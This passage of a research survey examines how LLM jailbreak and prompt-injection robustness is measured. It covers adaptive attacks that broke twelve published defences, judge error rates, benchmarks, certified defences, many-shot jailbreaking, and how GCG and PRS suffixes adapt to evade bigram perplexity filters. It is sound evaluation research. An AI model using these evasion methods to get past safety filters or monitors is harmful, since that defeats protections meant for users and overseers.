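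Researchers also need to describe the target exactly. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B and varied details that papers often leave out. With the developer's recommended chat template (the standard text placed around each message), the ASR was 77%. It was 85% with the template from a popular software library, 71% when they stored the weights at lower precision, and 47% when they left out the system message. These differences are as large as many of the improvements that papers claim for new attacks or defences.

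### Why attackers may now alter the weights

Fine-tuning and pruning give the attacker more power than anything else on the list. As the previous section explained, an attacker gains nothing by damaging an image classifier, but someone who wants harmful answers only needs a model that gives them. Leaving these actions out of the threat model would also understate what real attackers can do. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and retrain them, and the developer can't take them back. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model without showing them the weights.

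This extra power can reverse a ranking, just as extra attempts can. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes system-level defences, such as a filter on inputs or outputs, from model-level defences, such as safety training. A filter may be the better defence while the attacker has to go through the developer's website, but it is a separate program, so someone who has the weights can run the model without it. Safety training remains in the weights, although fine-tuning may weaken or remove it.

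Fine-tuning needs its own limit. If the training data is unrestricted, an attacker could train the model on the forbidden answer and then ask for it. As in the repetition problem from the previous section, the attacker gets back only what they put in. A threat model could cap the number of training examples or exclude examples that contain the answer. Pruning is less of a problem because deleting weights adds no new information.

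*Comparison requires valid measurement* leaves out attacks on weights because they need a different setup. At the very least, a success rate from fine-tuning shouldn't appear in the same ranking as one from prompts.

### The sanity check that no longer works

The measured success rate can be written as the true risk minus a shortfall $g$, which is how far the attacks in the test fall short of the best possible attack (ignoring sampling error and the judge's mistakes):

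$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{measured}} = R_D(B) - g, \qquad g \ge 0.$$

The tester sees only the measured attack success rate. A rate of 5% may mean that the defence is good or that the search for attacks was poor.

For image classifiers, a tester could distinguish the two with the unlimited-budget check described earlier. An attacker who may swap in a different picture can always change the label, so the tester knows in advance that $R_D(B) = 1$. If the measured rate is only 60%, $g$ must be 40 percentage points. The search is therefore faulty, and its failures inside the small ball don't show that the defence works. Schwinn and colleagues add that a defence which survived this check was probably relying on obscurity, hiding the information the attack needed without removing the weakness.

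For jailbreaks, nobody knows $R_D(B)$ in advance, even when the attacker may send any text. A model that refuses everything, for example, has a risk of 0 against every prompt. So if an unlimited automated attack fails, the tester can't tell whether the model is robust or the search is weak. Schwinn and colleagues concluded in 2025 that automated attacks made models look more robust than they were. The attacks' success rates were typically well below 100%, even against models with no added defence.

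Testers can partly replace the old check by running the attack on the same model without the defence. If the attack fails there too, testers can learn nothing about the defence from its failure against the defended model. But success on the undefended model doesn't show that the attack's search still works when the defence is in place.

Another old check was to confirm that an attack does better with a larger computing budget. This still catches some errors, but a success rate that stops rising is hard to interpret. In the experiments of Nasr and colleagues, the automated search could send 800 queries and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. It succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that people also attacked, while the human attackers, taken together, succeeded in all 29. A tester with only the automated results might have taken 69% for the true risk.

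### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one, testing two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. According to Nasr and colleagues, developers usually test such defences on fixed lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose searches with small budgets.

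Of the two jailbreak defences, RPO, which adds a protective text to the prompt, let through 98% of attacks, and Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model, let through all of them. Among the defences against prompt injection, MetaSecAlign let through 96% of attacks, compared with a reported 2%, and StruQ failed in every case tested. The paper on Data Sentinel had reported that the defence missed almost no attacks, but in the new test attackers got past it every time and redirected the model about as well as they could have without it.

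The researchers tested the other seven defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office and travel tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt, four others are filters, and MELON runs the agent twice and compares its actions. The table shows results with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini as the underlying models. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark.

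| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini | Fixed attack, Gemini | Adaptive search, Gemini | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
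| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped on that model. On Gemini, it made PIGuard and MELON look perfect. The success rate of old attacks is only a lower bound on the risk, so a rate of 0% gives no information about how high the risk is.

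The adaptive results don't give a reliable ranking either. Spotlighting has the highest attack success rate of the seven defences on Gemini and the lowest on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to compare defences. They used only about 80 test cases, their search varied a lot from run to run, and every figure is a lower bound. PIGuard has the lowest attack success rate on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a defence.

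The GPT-5 Mini column also shows that "broken" is a matter of degree, since about half the attacks still failed against Spotlighting and PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise the attacks' success rates, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors should not count as secure. Their results therefore describe $R_D(B)$ at a large $B$ and are less informative about casual attackers, who they agree can sometimes be stopped by filters.

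Their main lesson for evaluation is that a test can never prove a defence robust. Evaluators can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail. They advise researchers to attack their own defences by hand, release them in a form that others can easily attack, and give human testers full details of the defence.

### Do people still beat automated attacks?

The human results come from a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The 100% figure counts a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded, whereas the automated search ran only once on each scenario. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search's 69%, and the other two did worse than the search. So a large crowd beat one automated run, but a typical participant may not have.

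The competition also shows why an average over attackers is a poor estimate of risk. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with the PromptGuard filter. A filter that blocks suspicious inputs is unlikely to make attacks easier, so the participants behind the two groups of submissions probably differed in skill or effort. Against GPT-5 with the Protect AI filter, the share of successful submissions rounded to 0.0%, yet participants eventually defeated every challenge.

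It is uncertain whether automated attacks still trail human ones in late 2026. The study that Rando and colleagues cite as evidence that automated attacks were weaker is from 2024. The competition's results date from October 2025, and the automated search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose attacks. A newer attacking model, or several runs per scenario, could easily close the six-percentage-point gap between the search and the best individual human, though matching all the human participants combined would be harder.

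### Judges that err differently on different targets

Two tests with the same $B$ can still disagree because of the judge. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate of an attack. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. With one answer per request, the expected measurement is

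$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \mathrm{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha).$$

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example with two systems, A and B. The true success rate is 50% for both, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Even so, the expected ASR is 46% for A and 60% for B. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on system A, and 90% and 30% on system B. For 1,000 answers from each system, half of them harmful, the counts are:

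| | Harmful answers flagged (of 500) | Harmless answers flagged (of 500) | Judge's mistakes | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 380 | 80 | 120 + 80 = 200 | 46% |
| System B | 450 | 150 | 50 + 150 = 200 | 60% |

The judge makes 200 mistakes on each system, but on A it mostly misses harmful answers and on B it mostly flags harmless ones. System B therefore looks 14 percentage points less safe although the two are equally vulnerable. Researchers who know the error rates can correct for them:

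$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

For system A this gives $(0.46 - 0.16)/(0.76 - 0.16) = 0.5$, and the result for B is the same. The correction requires people to label a sample of answers from each system, and jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's error rates for each system separately.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* cites a case in which judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges on more than five million answers. The judges' attack success rates differed by up to 24 percentage points for some models and 25 for some attacks.

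The distortion can be much larger if two papers use different judges. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 examples. A judge that looks for set phrases wrongly flagged 64.2% of the harmless answers and missed 9.1% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe content, wrongly flagged 9.0% and missed 60.9%. If the true success rate were 30%, the measured rate under the formula above would be about 72% with the first judge and 18% with the second.

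Repeated attempts make false positives more likely, as Beyer and colleagues point out, because the judge can err on each extra answer. Llama 3 70B, the judge that Chao and colleagues chose, wrongly flagged 11.6% of harmless answers. If its errors were independent, ten harmless answers to one request would produce at least one false success about 71% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since the 300 examples included deliberately confusing ones and a plain refusal is easy to recognise. Still, false positives can push a measured ASR above the true risk, so it is a valid lower bound only if someone has checked the successes.

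### What the standard benchmarks fix and leave open

Benchmarks remove some of these differences by giving everyone the same requests and the same judge. Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench after finding at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier papers on automated attacks. They found that the length of the model's answer, which earlier papers had not standardised, could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. JailbreakBench followed two months later. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to turn jailbreak papers into working code, then runs all the attacks under one setup.

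| Benchmark | Same for everyone | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 harmful behaviours, answers of 512 tokens, a model that always picks its most probable next token, the judges | Each attack's access and effort |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, the judge, system prompts, chat templates, the way defences run | The attack's design, access, prompt length and number of queries |
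| Jailbreak Foundry | The requests, ten target models, GPT-4o as judge, the software that runs the attacks | Each attack's own settings, taken from its paper. White-box attacks and defences are future work |

A shared setting can be unrealistic. HarmBench makes results repeatable by having models always pick the most probable next token. Beyer and colleagues object that real chatbots choose tokens partly at random, and that a model that looks safe under HarmBench's rule may still produce harmful answers a significant fraction of the time in normal use.

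JailbreakBench (Chao et al.) leaves the design of attacks open because an adaptive attack has to differ from one defence to the next. This is a good reason not to standardise the attack, but a benchmark could still standardise the bound $B$ by giving every attacker the same access and number of attempts. JailbreakBench instead accepts attacks with any kind of access and records the access and average number of queries next to each result. For one defended Llama 2 model, its leaderboard listed attacks that used from 25 queries to 12.8 million.

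Even papers that name the same attack may run different versions of it. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, first from the papers alone and then using the original code as well. The average ASR was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. Much of the difference came from details the papers didn't spell out, such as default settings and prompt format. Across all 30 attacks they rebuilt, the ASR of their final versions differed from the published rates by 5.7 percentage points on average, and by as much as 20 in one case.

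A weak test of a model's robustness can go unnoticed for years, because attacks are the only way to observe robustness. Beyer and colleagues raise the objection that such problems may not matter much, since image generation advanced quickly although researchers criticised its standard measures as biased. That example is only partly reassuring, because anyone can see that a generated picture has improved without relying on those measures.

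Jailbreak Foundry's results also show how much the choice of summary statistic matters. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, had an average ASR of about 9% across the 30 attacks, the lowest of the ten models, while GPT-5.1 averaged 29.5%. But the most successful attack on each model worked 82% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B and 94% against GPT-5.1. An attacker can use whichever attack works best, so the maximum is a better measure of risk than the average, and by that measure the two models are much closer. However, neither maximum measures risk at a stated $B$, because each of the 30 attacks ran with the number of attempts and turns used in its own paper.

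## Can the prompt itself be bounded, by length or by fluency?

A shared limit on prompts would remove one of the differences between tests. Length and fluency are the obvious candidates, because a computer can check either from the prompt alone. A developer could enforce such a limit by refusing every prompt that breaks it. Nobody can enforce the pixel limit of 8/255 this way, because a classifier in use has no original picture to compare its input with.

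### Suffixes of a fixed length

Search attacks such as GCG already have a length limit of sorts, because the suffix has a set length, often 20 tokens. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, write the permitted set for a request $P$ as

$$\mathrm{SuffixTM}(P, l) = \{\, P + s \;:\; |s| \le l \,\},$$

where $+$ joins two texts and $|s|$ is the number of tokens in the suffix $s$. This looks like a plain cap on length, but it is an input-dependent constraint. Every permitted prompt has to begin with $P$ word for word, so an attacker who rewords the request has left the set, however short the new prompt is. Only a cap on the whole prompt would be input-independent.

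Within this set, longer suffixes make stronger attacks. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, tested whether models must be trained on equally long suffixes to resist them. They attacked five open models with GCG, trained the models to refuse the resulting prompts, and then attacked them again with suffixes of other lengths. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment.

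They also prove a bound on the error of a much simpler system, a one-layer transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. The bound grows with

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}},$$

where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the numbers of tampered examples in the attack and in training. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, doubling the training suffix keeps the ratio the same. That is encouraging for developers, because long suffixes are expensive to search for. But the theorem confines each tampered example to a small ball, and all the experiments use suffixes. Neither has any bearing on an attacker who rewrites the request.

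### What a certificate for suffixes proves

Kumar and colleagues propose a defence called erase-and-check, with a proof that covers every suffix up to a chosen length $d$. It uses a safety filter, which labels text as harmful or safe. The defence runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on until it has erased $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the defence rejects the prompt.

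The proof is short. If the attacker appended a suffix of at most $d$ tokens, then one of the erased versions is exactly the original request $P$. So if the filter flags $P$ on its own, the defence rejects $P + s$, whatever $s$ is. Let $F$ equal 1 when the filter flags a text and $EC$ equal 1 when erase-and-check rejects it. Averaged over harmful requests $P$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[EC(P + s)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_P\big[F(P)\big] \qquad \text{for every } s \text{ with } |s| \le d.$$

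A tester can therefore certify the defence without running any attack, by measuring how often the filter flags plain harmful requests. Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 requests, and DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose, flagged 100% of 120. Without the erasing step, however, 20-token suffixes found by GCG made the DistilBERT filter label every harmful request safe.

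A filter that flagged everything would also get a perfect certificate, so the defence has to be tested on harmless prompts as well. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, it accepted 97% of them using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT. Each extra version gives the filter another chance to raise a false alarm, and the number of versions rises steeply if the attacker may put tokens anywhere. For a 50-token prompt and at most 20 erased tokens, the counts are:

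| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block, anywhere | about 800 |
| Scattered anywhere | about $10^{14}$ |

Even with the small classifier, the scattered case took 4.6 seconds per prompt for four erased tokens and 28 seconds for six. Kumar and colleagues offer faster variants that check only some of the versions. One that checks a random 30% still caught more than 90% of GCG prompts, but it provides no certificate.

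SmoothLLM, another defence with a certificate, makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters in each at random and goes by the majority of the model's answers. Its certificate assumes that the attack is fragile, meaning that it fails once at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed. If the changes break the attack in each copy with probability $p$, independently, the defence holds with probability

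$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} p^t (1-p)^{N-t}$$

for $N$ copies. With ten copies this is above 99.9% for $p = 0.9$ but only 15% for $p = 0.3$, so voting helps against fragile attacks and hurts against sturdy ones.

Neither certificate helps against a role-play prompt, because the prompt has no suffix to erase and a few misspelt words don't change its story. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, collected from more than 40 public sources, on six open models. The average ASR was 13.3% without a defence, 13.2% with erase-and-check (whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt) and 15.2% with SmoothLLM.

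These averages are less reliable than they look. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so nearly all the successes come from the other two, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. Under erase-and-check, the attack success rate for one of the four, DeepSeek-R1, rose from 0% to 11%. A filter in front of a model can't make it answer more often, so some of the change must be noise. The paper also highlights that SmoothLLM raised Phi-4's rate from 24% to 38%, with a p-value of about 0.03. But it compares 30 pairs of model and defence without correcting for that, so about one such result would be expected by chance. The theory still predicts the flat line across erasure depths, because a certificate for suffixes covers the prompts around one wording of a request, and most jailbreaks fall outside that set.

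### Why a cap on the whole prompt looks arbitrary

A cap on total length applies however the attacker words the request. Every model already has such a cap in its context window, but context windows have grown too fast to serve as a standard. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports that they grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million over the course of 2023.

Anil and colleagues studied many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that needs a long prompt. It fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then puts the real request at the end. On Claude 2.0, the attack didn't work with 5 exchanges but worked consistently with 256. The share of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

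They found that the effect follows a power law in the number of examples $n$:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \Pr(\text{harmful answer})\big] = A\, n^{-a} + K.$$

The left side is large when the harmful answer is improbable. $A$ sets the overall level, $a$ sets how quickly extra examples help, and $K$ is a floor that the left side cannot go below, however many examples are added. With invented values of $A = 32$, $a = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, the left side is 8 with 16 examples, 4 with 64 and 2 with 256, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.03%, 2% and 14%. Because the probability rises smoothly with $n$, no particular $n$ separates safe prompts from dangerous ones.

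Safety training didn't produce such a point either. Standard methods made harmful answers to short prompts less likely, which is equivalent to increasing $A$, but they did not reduce $a$. If training doubled $A$ in the example, the attacker would need 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach 14%. Training the models specifically to refuse many-shot prompts had the same limitation. Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author, reports that modifying the prompt before the model reads it worked better, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

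The evidence on how far the law extends is mixed. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law on Llama 3.1 8B. *PANDAS* (2025), which also tested 8-billion-parameter models, found that success did not rise consistently with the number of examples. Both findings can be true, because the first is about the probability of a given harmful answer and the second is about the share of attacks that succeed. *PANDAS* suggests that small models make poor use of long prompts, or that their developers trained them against many-shot attacks of a particular length. Its own attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B with 64 examples.

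An arbitrary cap on prompt length would also restrict ordinary users, who sometimes need long prompts. People give a model many worked examples to teach it a task, and *Many-shot jailbreaking*, Anthropic's summary of its research, reports that performance on harmless tasks improves with the number of examples, following the same kind of power law as the attack. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) cites work that used as many as 2,000 examples, and other work with prompts of up to a million tokens. A cap of 4,000 tokens would exclude most of these uses along with the attack, and would prevent users from asking about a long contract.

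A length cap would also do little against attacks that fit under it. Anil and colleagues shortened their attack by combining it with a second jailbreak technique. The suffixes in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) average about three tokens and read like normal text, so they satisfy both a 20-token cap and a fluency filter. A stated maximum length is still useful in a benchmark because it is exact and easy to check, but considerations of harm don't determine what the maximum should be. (Theorems that relate prompt length to what an attacker can elicit belong with the guarantees discussed later.)

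### A limit on how unnatural a prompt may look

Boreiko and colleagues instead require prompts to be sufficiently fluent. The suffixes that GCG and PRS find usually look like gibberish, and developers have long used perplexity to filter out such text. Earlier filters computed perplexity with a language model, so a prompt's score depended on the model, and the model itself could be attacked. Boreiko and colleagues replace the model with a table of word-pair counts, so every attacker faces the same rule and anyone can see which pair caused a rejection.

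They took about a trillion tokens from Dolma, a public collection of text, including web pages, books, Reddit posts, scientific papers and program code. They split the text with Llama 2's tokenizer and counted how often each token $v$ directly follows each token $u$. Such a pair is called a bigram. A pair that never occurred would get probability zero, so they add 1 to every count, which is known as Laplace smoothing. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens this gives

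$$P(v \mid u) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(u, v) + 1}{\mathrm{count}(u) + V}.$$

If $u$ occurred a billion times and $v$ never followed it, the estimated probability of $v$ after $u$ is about $10^{-9}$. If $u$ had occurred only a million times, it would be about $10^{-6}$. An unseen pair is therefore stronger evidence of gibberish when its first token is common than when it is rare.

The rule looks at eight tokens at a time. A window $w_1, \dots, w_8$ contains seven bigrams, and its perplexity is

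$$\mathrm{PPL}_2(w_1, \dots, w_8) = \left( \prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})} \right)^{1/7}.$$

This is one divided by the geometric mean of the seven probabilities. The window slides along the prompt one token at a time, and the prompt is allowed only if every window scores below 38,276.

Consider a window in which six bigrams have probability $10^{-2}$ and one has probability $10^{-9}$. The product of the inverses is $10^{12} \times 10^{9} = 10^{21}$, and its seventh root is 1,000, so the window passes. If all seven have probability $10^{-5}$, the product is $10^{35}$ and the perplexity is 100,000, so it fails. Mixtures of ordinary and very rare pairs give:

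| Bigrams at $10^{-2}$ | Bigrams at $10^{-9}$ | Perplexity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1,000 | pass |
| 5 | 2 | 10,000 | pass |
| 4 | 3 | 100,000 | fail |

A typing error or an unusual name gets through, but a run of improbable pairs doesn't.

Boreiko and colleagues scored ten million windows of natural text that they had kept out of the counts, and set the threshold at 38,276 to accept 99.9% of them. This threshold also accepted 99.9% of the prompts in a separate collection of instructions to chatbots. They chose bigrams and windows of eight tokens by comparing natural text with 95 suffixes made by GCG, none of which passed. Counting longer sequences, of up to six tokens, separated the two less well, because much natural text contains six-token sequences that never occur in the data used for the counts.

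A limit checked on every window is more likely to reject long prompts, because they contain more windows. The instructions in the separate collection average 30 tokens. A 1,000-token prompt has 993 windows, and if each failed independently with probability 0.1%, the rule would reject the prompt 63% of the time. The real rate should be much lower, since neighbouring windows share most of their tokens and instructions seem to be more predictable than text in general. Still, the 99.9% acceptance rate for short instructions may not hold for prompts that include a long report.

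### Gibberish attacks adapt to the limit

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. The models had 1 to 13 billion parameters, and all received Llama 2's safety-focused system prompt. The researchers ran each attack twice, first in its usual form, with no fluency limit, and then adapted to satisfy the limit.

The adapted GCG chose replacement tokens only from those that kept the prompt under the threshold. PRS drew on the 100,000 most probable bigrams and kept a change only if it passed the filter and made the harmful answer more likely. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion bigrams, so PRS could use only about one in ten thousand. The other three attacks discarded any candidate that failed the filter.

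| Attack | How it changes the prompt | Average ASR, no limit | Average ASR, adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random search for a suffix, inside a fixed template | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GCG | Gradient-guided search for a suffix | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN | Evolves a fluent text placed before the request | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| PAIR | An attacking model rewrites the request | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| BEAST | Appends tokens that a language model finds likely | 0.10 | 0.10 |

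Once PRS and GCG searched within the fluency limit, they beat AutoDAN, BEAST and PAIR on average. People had often dismissed PRS and GCG as impractical because their usual forms fail the filter almost every time. The other three produce readable text by design, so the limit affects them little, and they would have seemed stronger if the filter had only been applied to existing attack prompts. Like testing a defence only on old attacks, that comparison is misleading because it uses versions of PRS and GCG that were not designed to meet the limit.

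The models behind this average differed widely. Adapted PRS fell from 0.82 to 0.63 on Llama 2 7B and from 0.95 to 0.80 on Llama 3 8B, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 on Llama 3.1 8B. Boreiko and colleagues found that the usual PRS attack on Llama 3.1 already relied on fairly common bigrams, so the limit barely weakened it. They suggest that Llama 3.1's developers may have trained the model against gibberish.

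The results are stronger evidence for PRS than for search attacks in general. PRS's hand-written template may explain some of its lead over PAIR, and GCG, which has no template, leads AutoDAN by only five points under the limit. Each attack kept its own stopping rule, so they didn't all use the same amount of computation. All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so the success rates don't show how vulnerable current models are.

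A string can also satisfy a bigram limit without making sense as a sentence, because the rule checks only whether each token plausibly follows the one before it. For ordinary text and most attacks, the bigram score is a rough upper bound on the perplexity that Llama 2 7B assigns. Boreiko and colleagues exclude the attacks they optimised against the bigram score alone, which are the ones where the difference between passing the limit and being fluent matters. When they adapted PRS to filters based on Llama 2's own perplexity, it still succeeded on 62% of 50 requests, the same rate as under the bigram limit, though it needed more compute. The reversal therefore isn't just an artefact of a crude score.

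### Whom the limit rejects

A natural bound on prompts should treat all natural text the same, no matter who wrote it. Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 requests into twelve languages and counted how many failed the filter. Each translation was ordinary text in its language, so a failure shows a problem with the filter.

| Language | Rejected | Language | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% | Spanish | 26.3% |
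| Hungarian | 60.3% | Turkish | 17.3% |
| Polish | 52.3% | Russian | 1.0% |
| Czech | 51.7% | Japanese | 0.3% |
| French | 37.7% | Korean | 0.0% |
| German | 29.0% | Chinese | 0.0% |

The filter rejected 0.3% of the English originals, or one request. Dolma is officially an English collection, so some trouble with other languages was likely. Boreiko and colleagues explain the pattern by morphology. Languages such as Finnish build long words from many parts, and the filter rejected on average 41.8% of requests in such languages, against 15.5% in languages with simpler word structure.

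Morphology doesn't fit all the numbers, though. Russian has rich word endings but almost no rejections, while French was on the simpler side and had a rejection rate of more than a third. The alphabet fits better, since all eight languages written in Latin letters had rejection rates above 17% and the four in other scripts had rates of 1% or less. This is probably because a tokenizer built mainly for English cuts Finnish into pieces of English words, which then appear in an order English never uses. It cuts Chinese or Russian into single characters or other small units, whose pairs recur often enough to look normal.

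If that is right, the zero rejection rate in Chinese may mean that the filter can't distinguish natural Chinese from a random string of Chinese characters. The limit would then barely constrain an attacker who uses those characters. Boreiko and colleagues didn't test this, but they say that future benchmarks would need balanced training text and tokenizers suited to each language. However, the threshold would then change with every revision of the training text, which would remove any reason to treat 38,276 as a standard.

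Programmers often send code to models, so the bigram counts have to include bigrams from code. But this also lets attackers use them, and on most of the models examined, successful PRS and GCG suffixes relied on them. Passwords, chemical formulas and encoded files are also legitimate inputs, but no collection of text will contain most of their bigrams.

*Broken-Token* (2025) discusses the bigram filter and proposes a different measure for encoded or enciphered text, the average number of characters per token. Tokenizers give frequent strings their own tokens and build unfamiliar ones from short pieces, so enciphered text has unusually few characters per token. The measure needs no training text beyond what was used for the tokenizer. It detects encoded text well, but it can't tell a disguised request from a harmless encoded file because it responds to the encoding and not the content. It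 isn't meant to catch fluent attacks.

A stricter threshold blocks more attacks but also rejects more natural text. On the first 50 requests, PRS succeeded 90% of the time against Llama 2 7B with no filter and 62% with the threshold that accepts 99.9% of natural text. With a threshold that accepts 95%, it struggled to exceed 25%. That threshold rejects 5% of natural text instead of 0.1%, which Boreiko and colleagues concede may be unacceptable in practice.

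The gain may not carry over to other models either. When attack prompts made under thresholds of varying strictness were sent to three GPT models and three large open models, the attack success rate stayed high at every threshold for most of them. So the steep drop on Llama 2 7B partly reflects how much that model's weaknesses depend on rare token pairs.

### A rule for attackers or a description of one filter?

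Boreiko and colleagues justify the limit partly on the grounds that perplexity filters are an established defence. Nvidia, for example, recommends one in its guidance for production systems. An attacker who expects such a filter has to write prompts that pass it, so perplexity is a constraint in practice.

This is a sound reason to test under the limit, but only where someone runs the filter. The attacker's goal doesn't require natural text, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the filter.

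The limit therefore describes a system more than it describes attackers. The adapted success rates apply to a model with a bigram filter and Llama 2's system prompt. On that reading, the fall from 0.89 to 0.82 is roughly the filter's effect on the strongest of five attacks, and 0.89 is the relevant figure for a developer who doesn't use the filter. The reason for the pixel limit, by contrast, held whether or not anyone deployed a defence. There is no similar reason to count a prompt scoring 38,000 as a legitimate test of a model but not one scoring 39,000.

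Fluent attacks also raise doubt about whether the limit measures anything relevant to safety. Pratap and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, though not the bigram one, on their role-play and persona prompts. It flagged none of 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The number of records overstates the evidence, since they come from 100 prompts run on six models and scored at five thresholds. But the result still clearly suggests that the filter misses fluent attacks, and the inventors of that kind of filter had warned that it misses prompts written by people. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) adds that a prompt's perplexity only weakly predicts whether an attack fails, except at high values, where some attacks still succeed.

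Those results are strong evidence against perplexity as a defence, but weaker evidence against it as a rule for comparisons. An ideal rule would only have to put persuasive prompts and gibberish attacks under the same conditions, not stop the persuasive ones. The bigram limit did that well enough to correct a mistaken ranking, but researchers have not adopted it as a common rule. Jailbreak Foundry kept each attack's own settings. *Broken-Token*, *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* and the audit by Pratap and colleagues all treat perplexity as a property of particular filters, which they try to improve, evade or test.

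## Can the attacker be bounded by queries or computing power instead?

Limits on length and fluency restrict which prompts an attacker may send, whereas a limit on effort restricts only the search for one. The permitted set $C$ can then be all of $V^*$, while the bound $B$ caps how many answers the attacker may get from the model or how much computation they may use. This avoids having to decide whether a strange-looking prompt is legitimate. Real attackers also have limited time, accounts and hardware, although some have much less than others.

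### The work factor

Classical security usually measures a system's strength by its work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it. A cipher with a 128-bit key, for example, is breakable in principle, because an attacker can try every key. Finding the right one takes about $2^{127}$ guesses on average, or $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. A machine that tried $10^{18}$ keys a second would need about five trillion years, so cryptographers don't count this as a weakness.

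*Risk Under Pressure* proposes to judge language models in the same way, by whether a jailbreak is feasible on a realistic budget and not only by whether one exists. Let $B$ now be a single number of queries or FLOPs, and let $R_D(B)$ be the risk of a defence $D$ as before, the highest success rate that any attack within $B$ can reach. The work factor of $D$ at success rate $\tau$ is then

$$W_D(\tau) = \inf\{B : R_D(B) \ge \tau\},$$

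the smallest budget with which the best possible attack succeeds on a share $\tau$ of the requests. Tests can only bound it from above. If some attack reaches 50% with a budget of 20, then $W_D(0.5) \le 20$, but a cheaper attack may turn up next month. Cryptographers usually can't rule out a shortcut either. They do have decades of failed attempts on the standard ciphers to point to, whereas most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked gave way to the first attacks adapted to them.

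### What counts as a query

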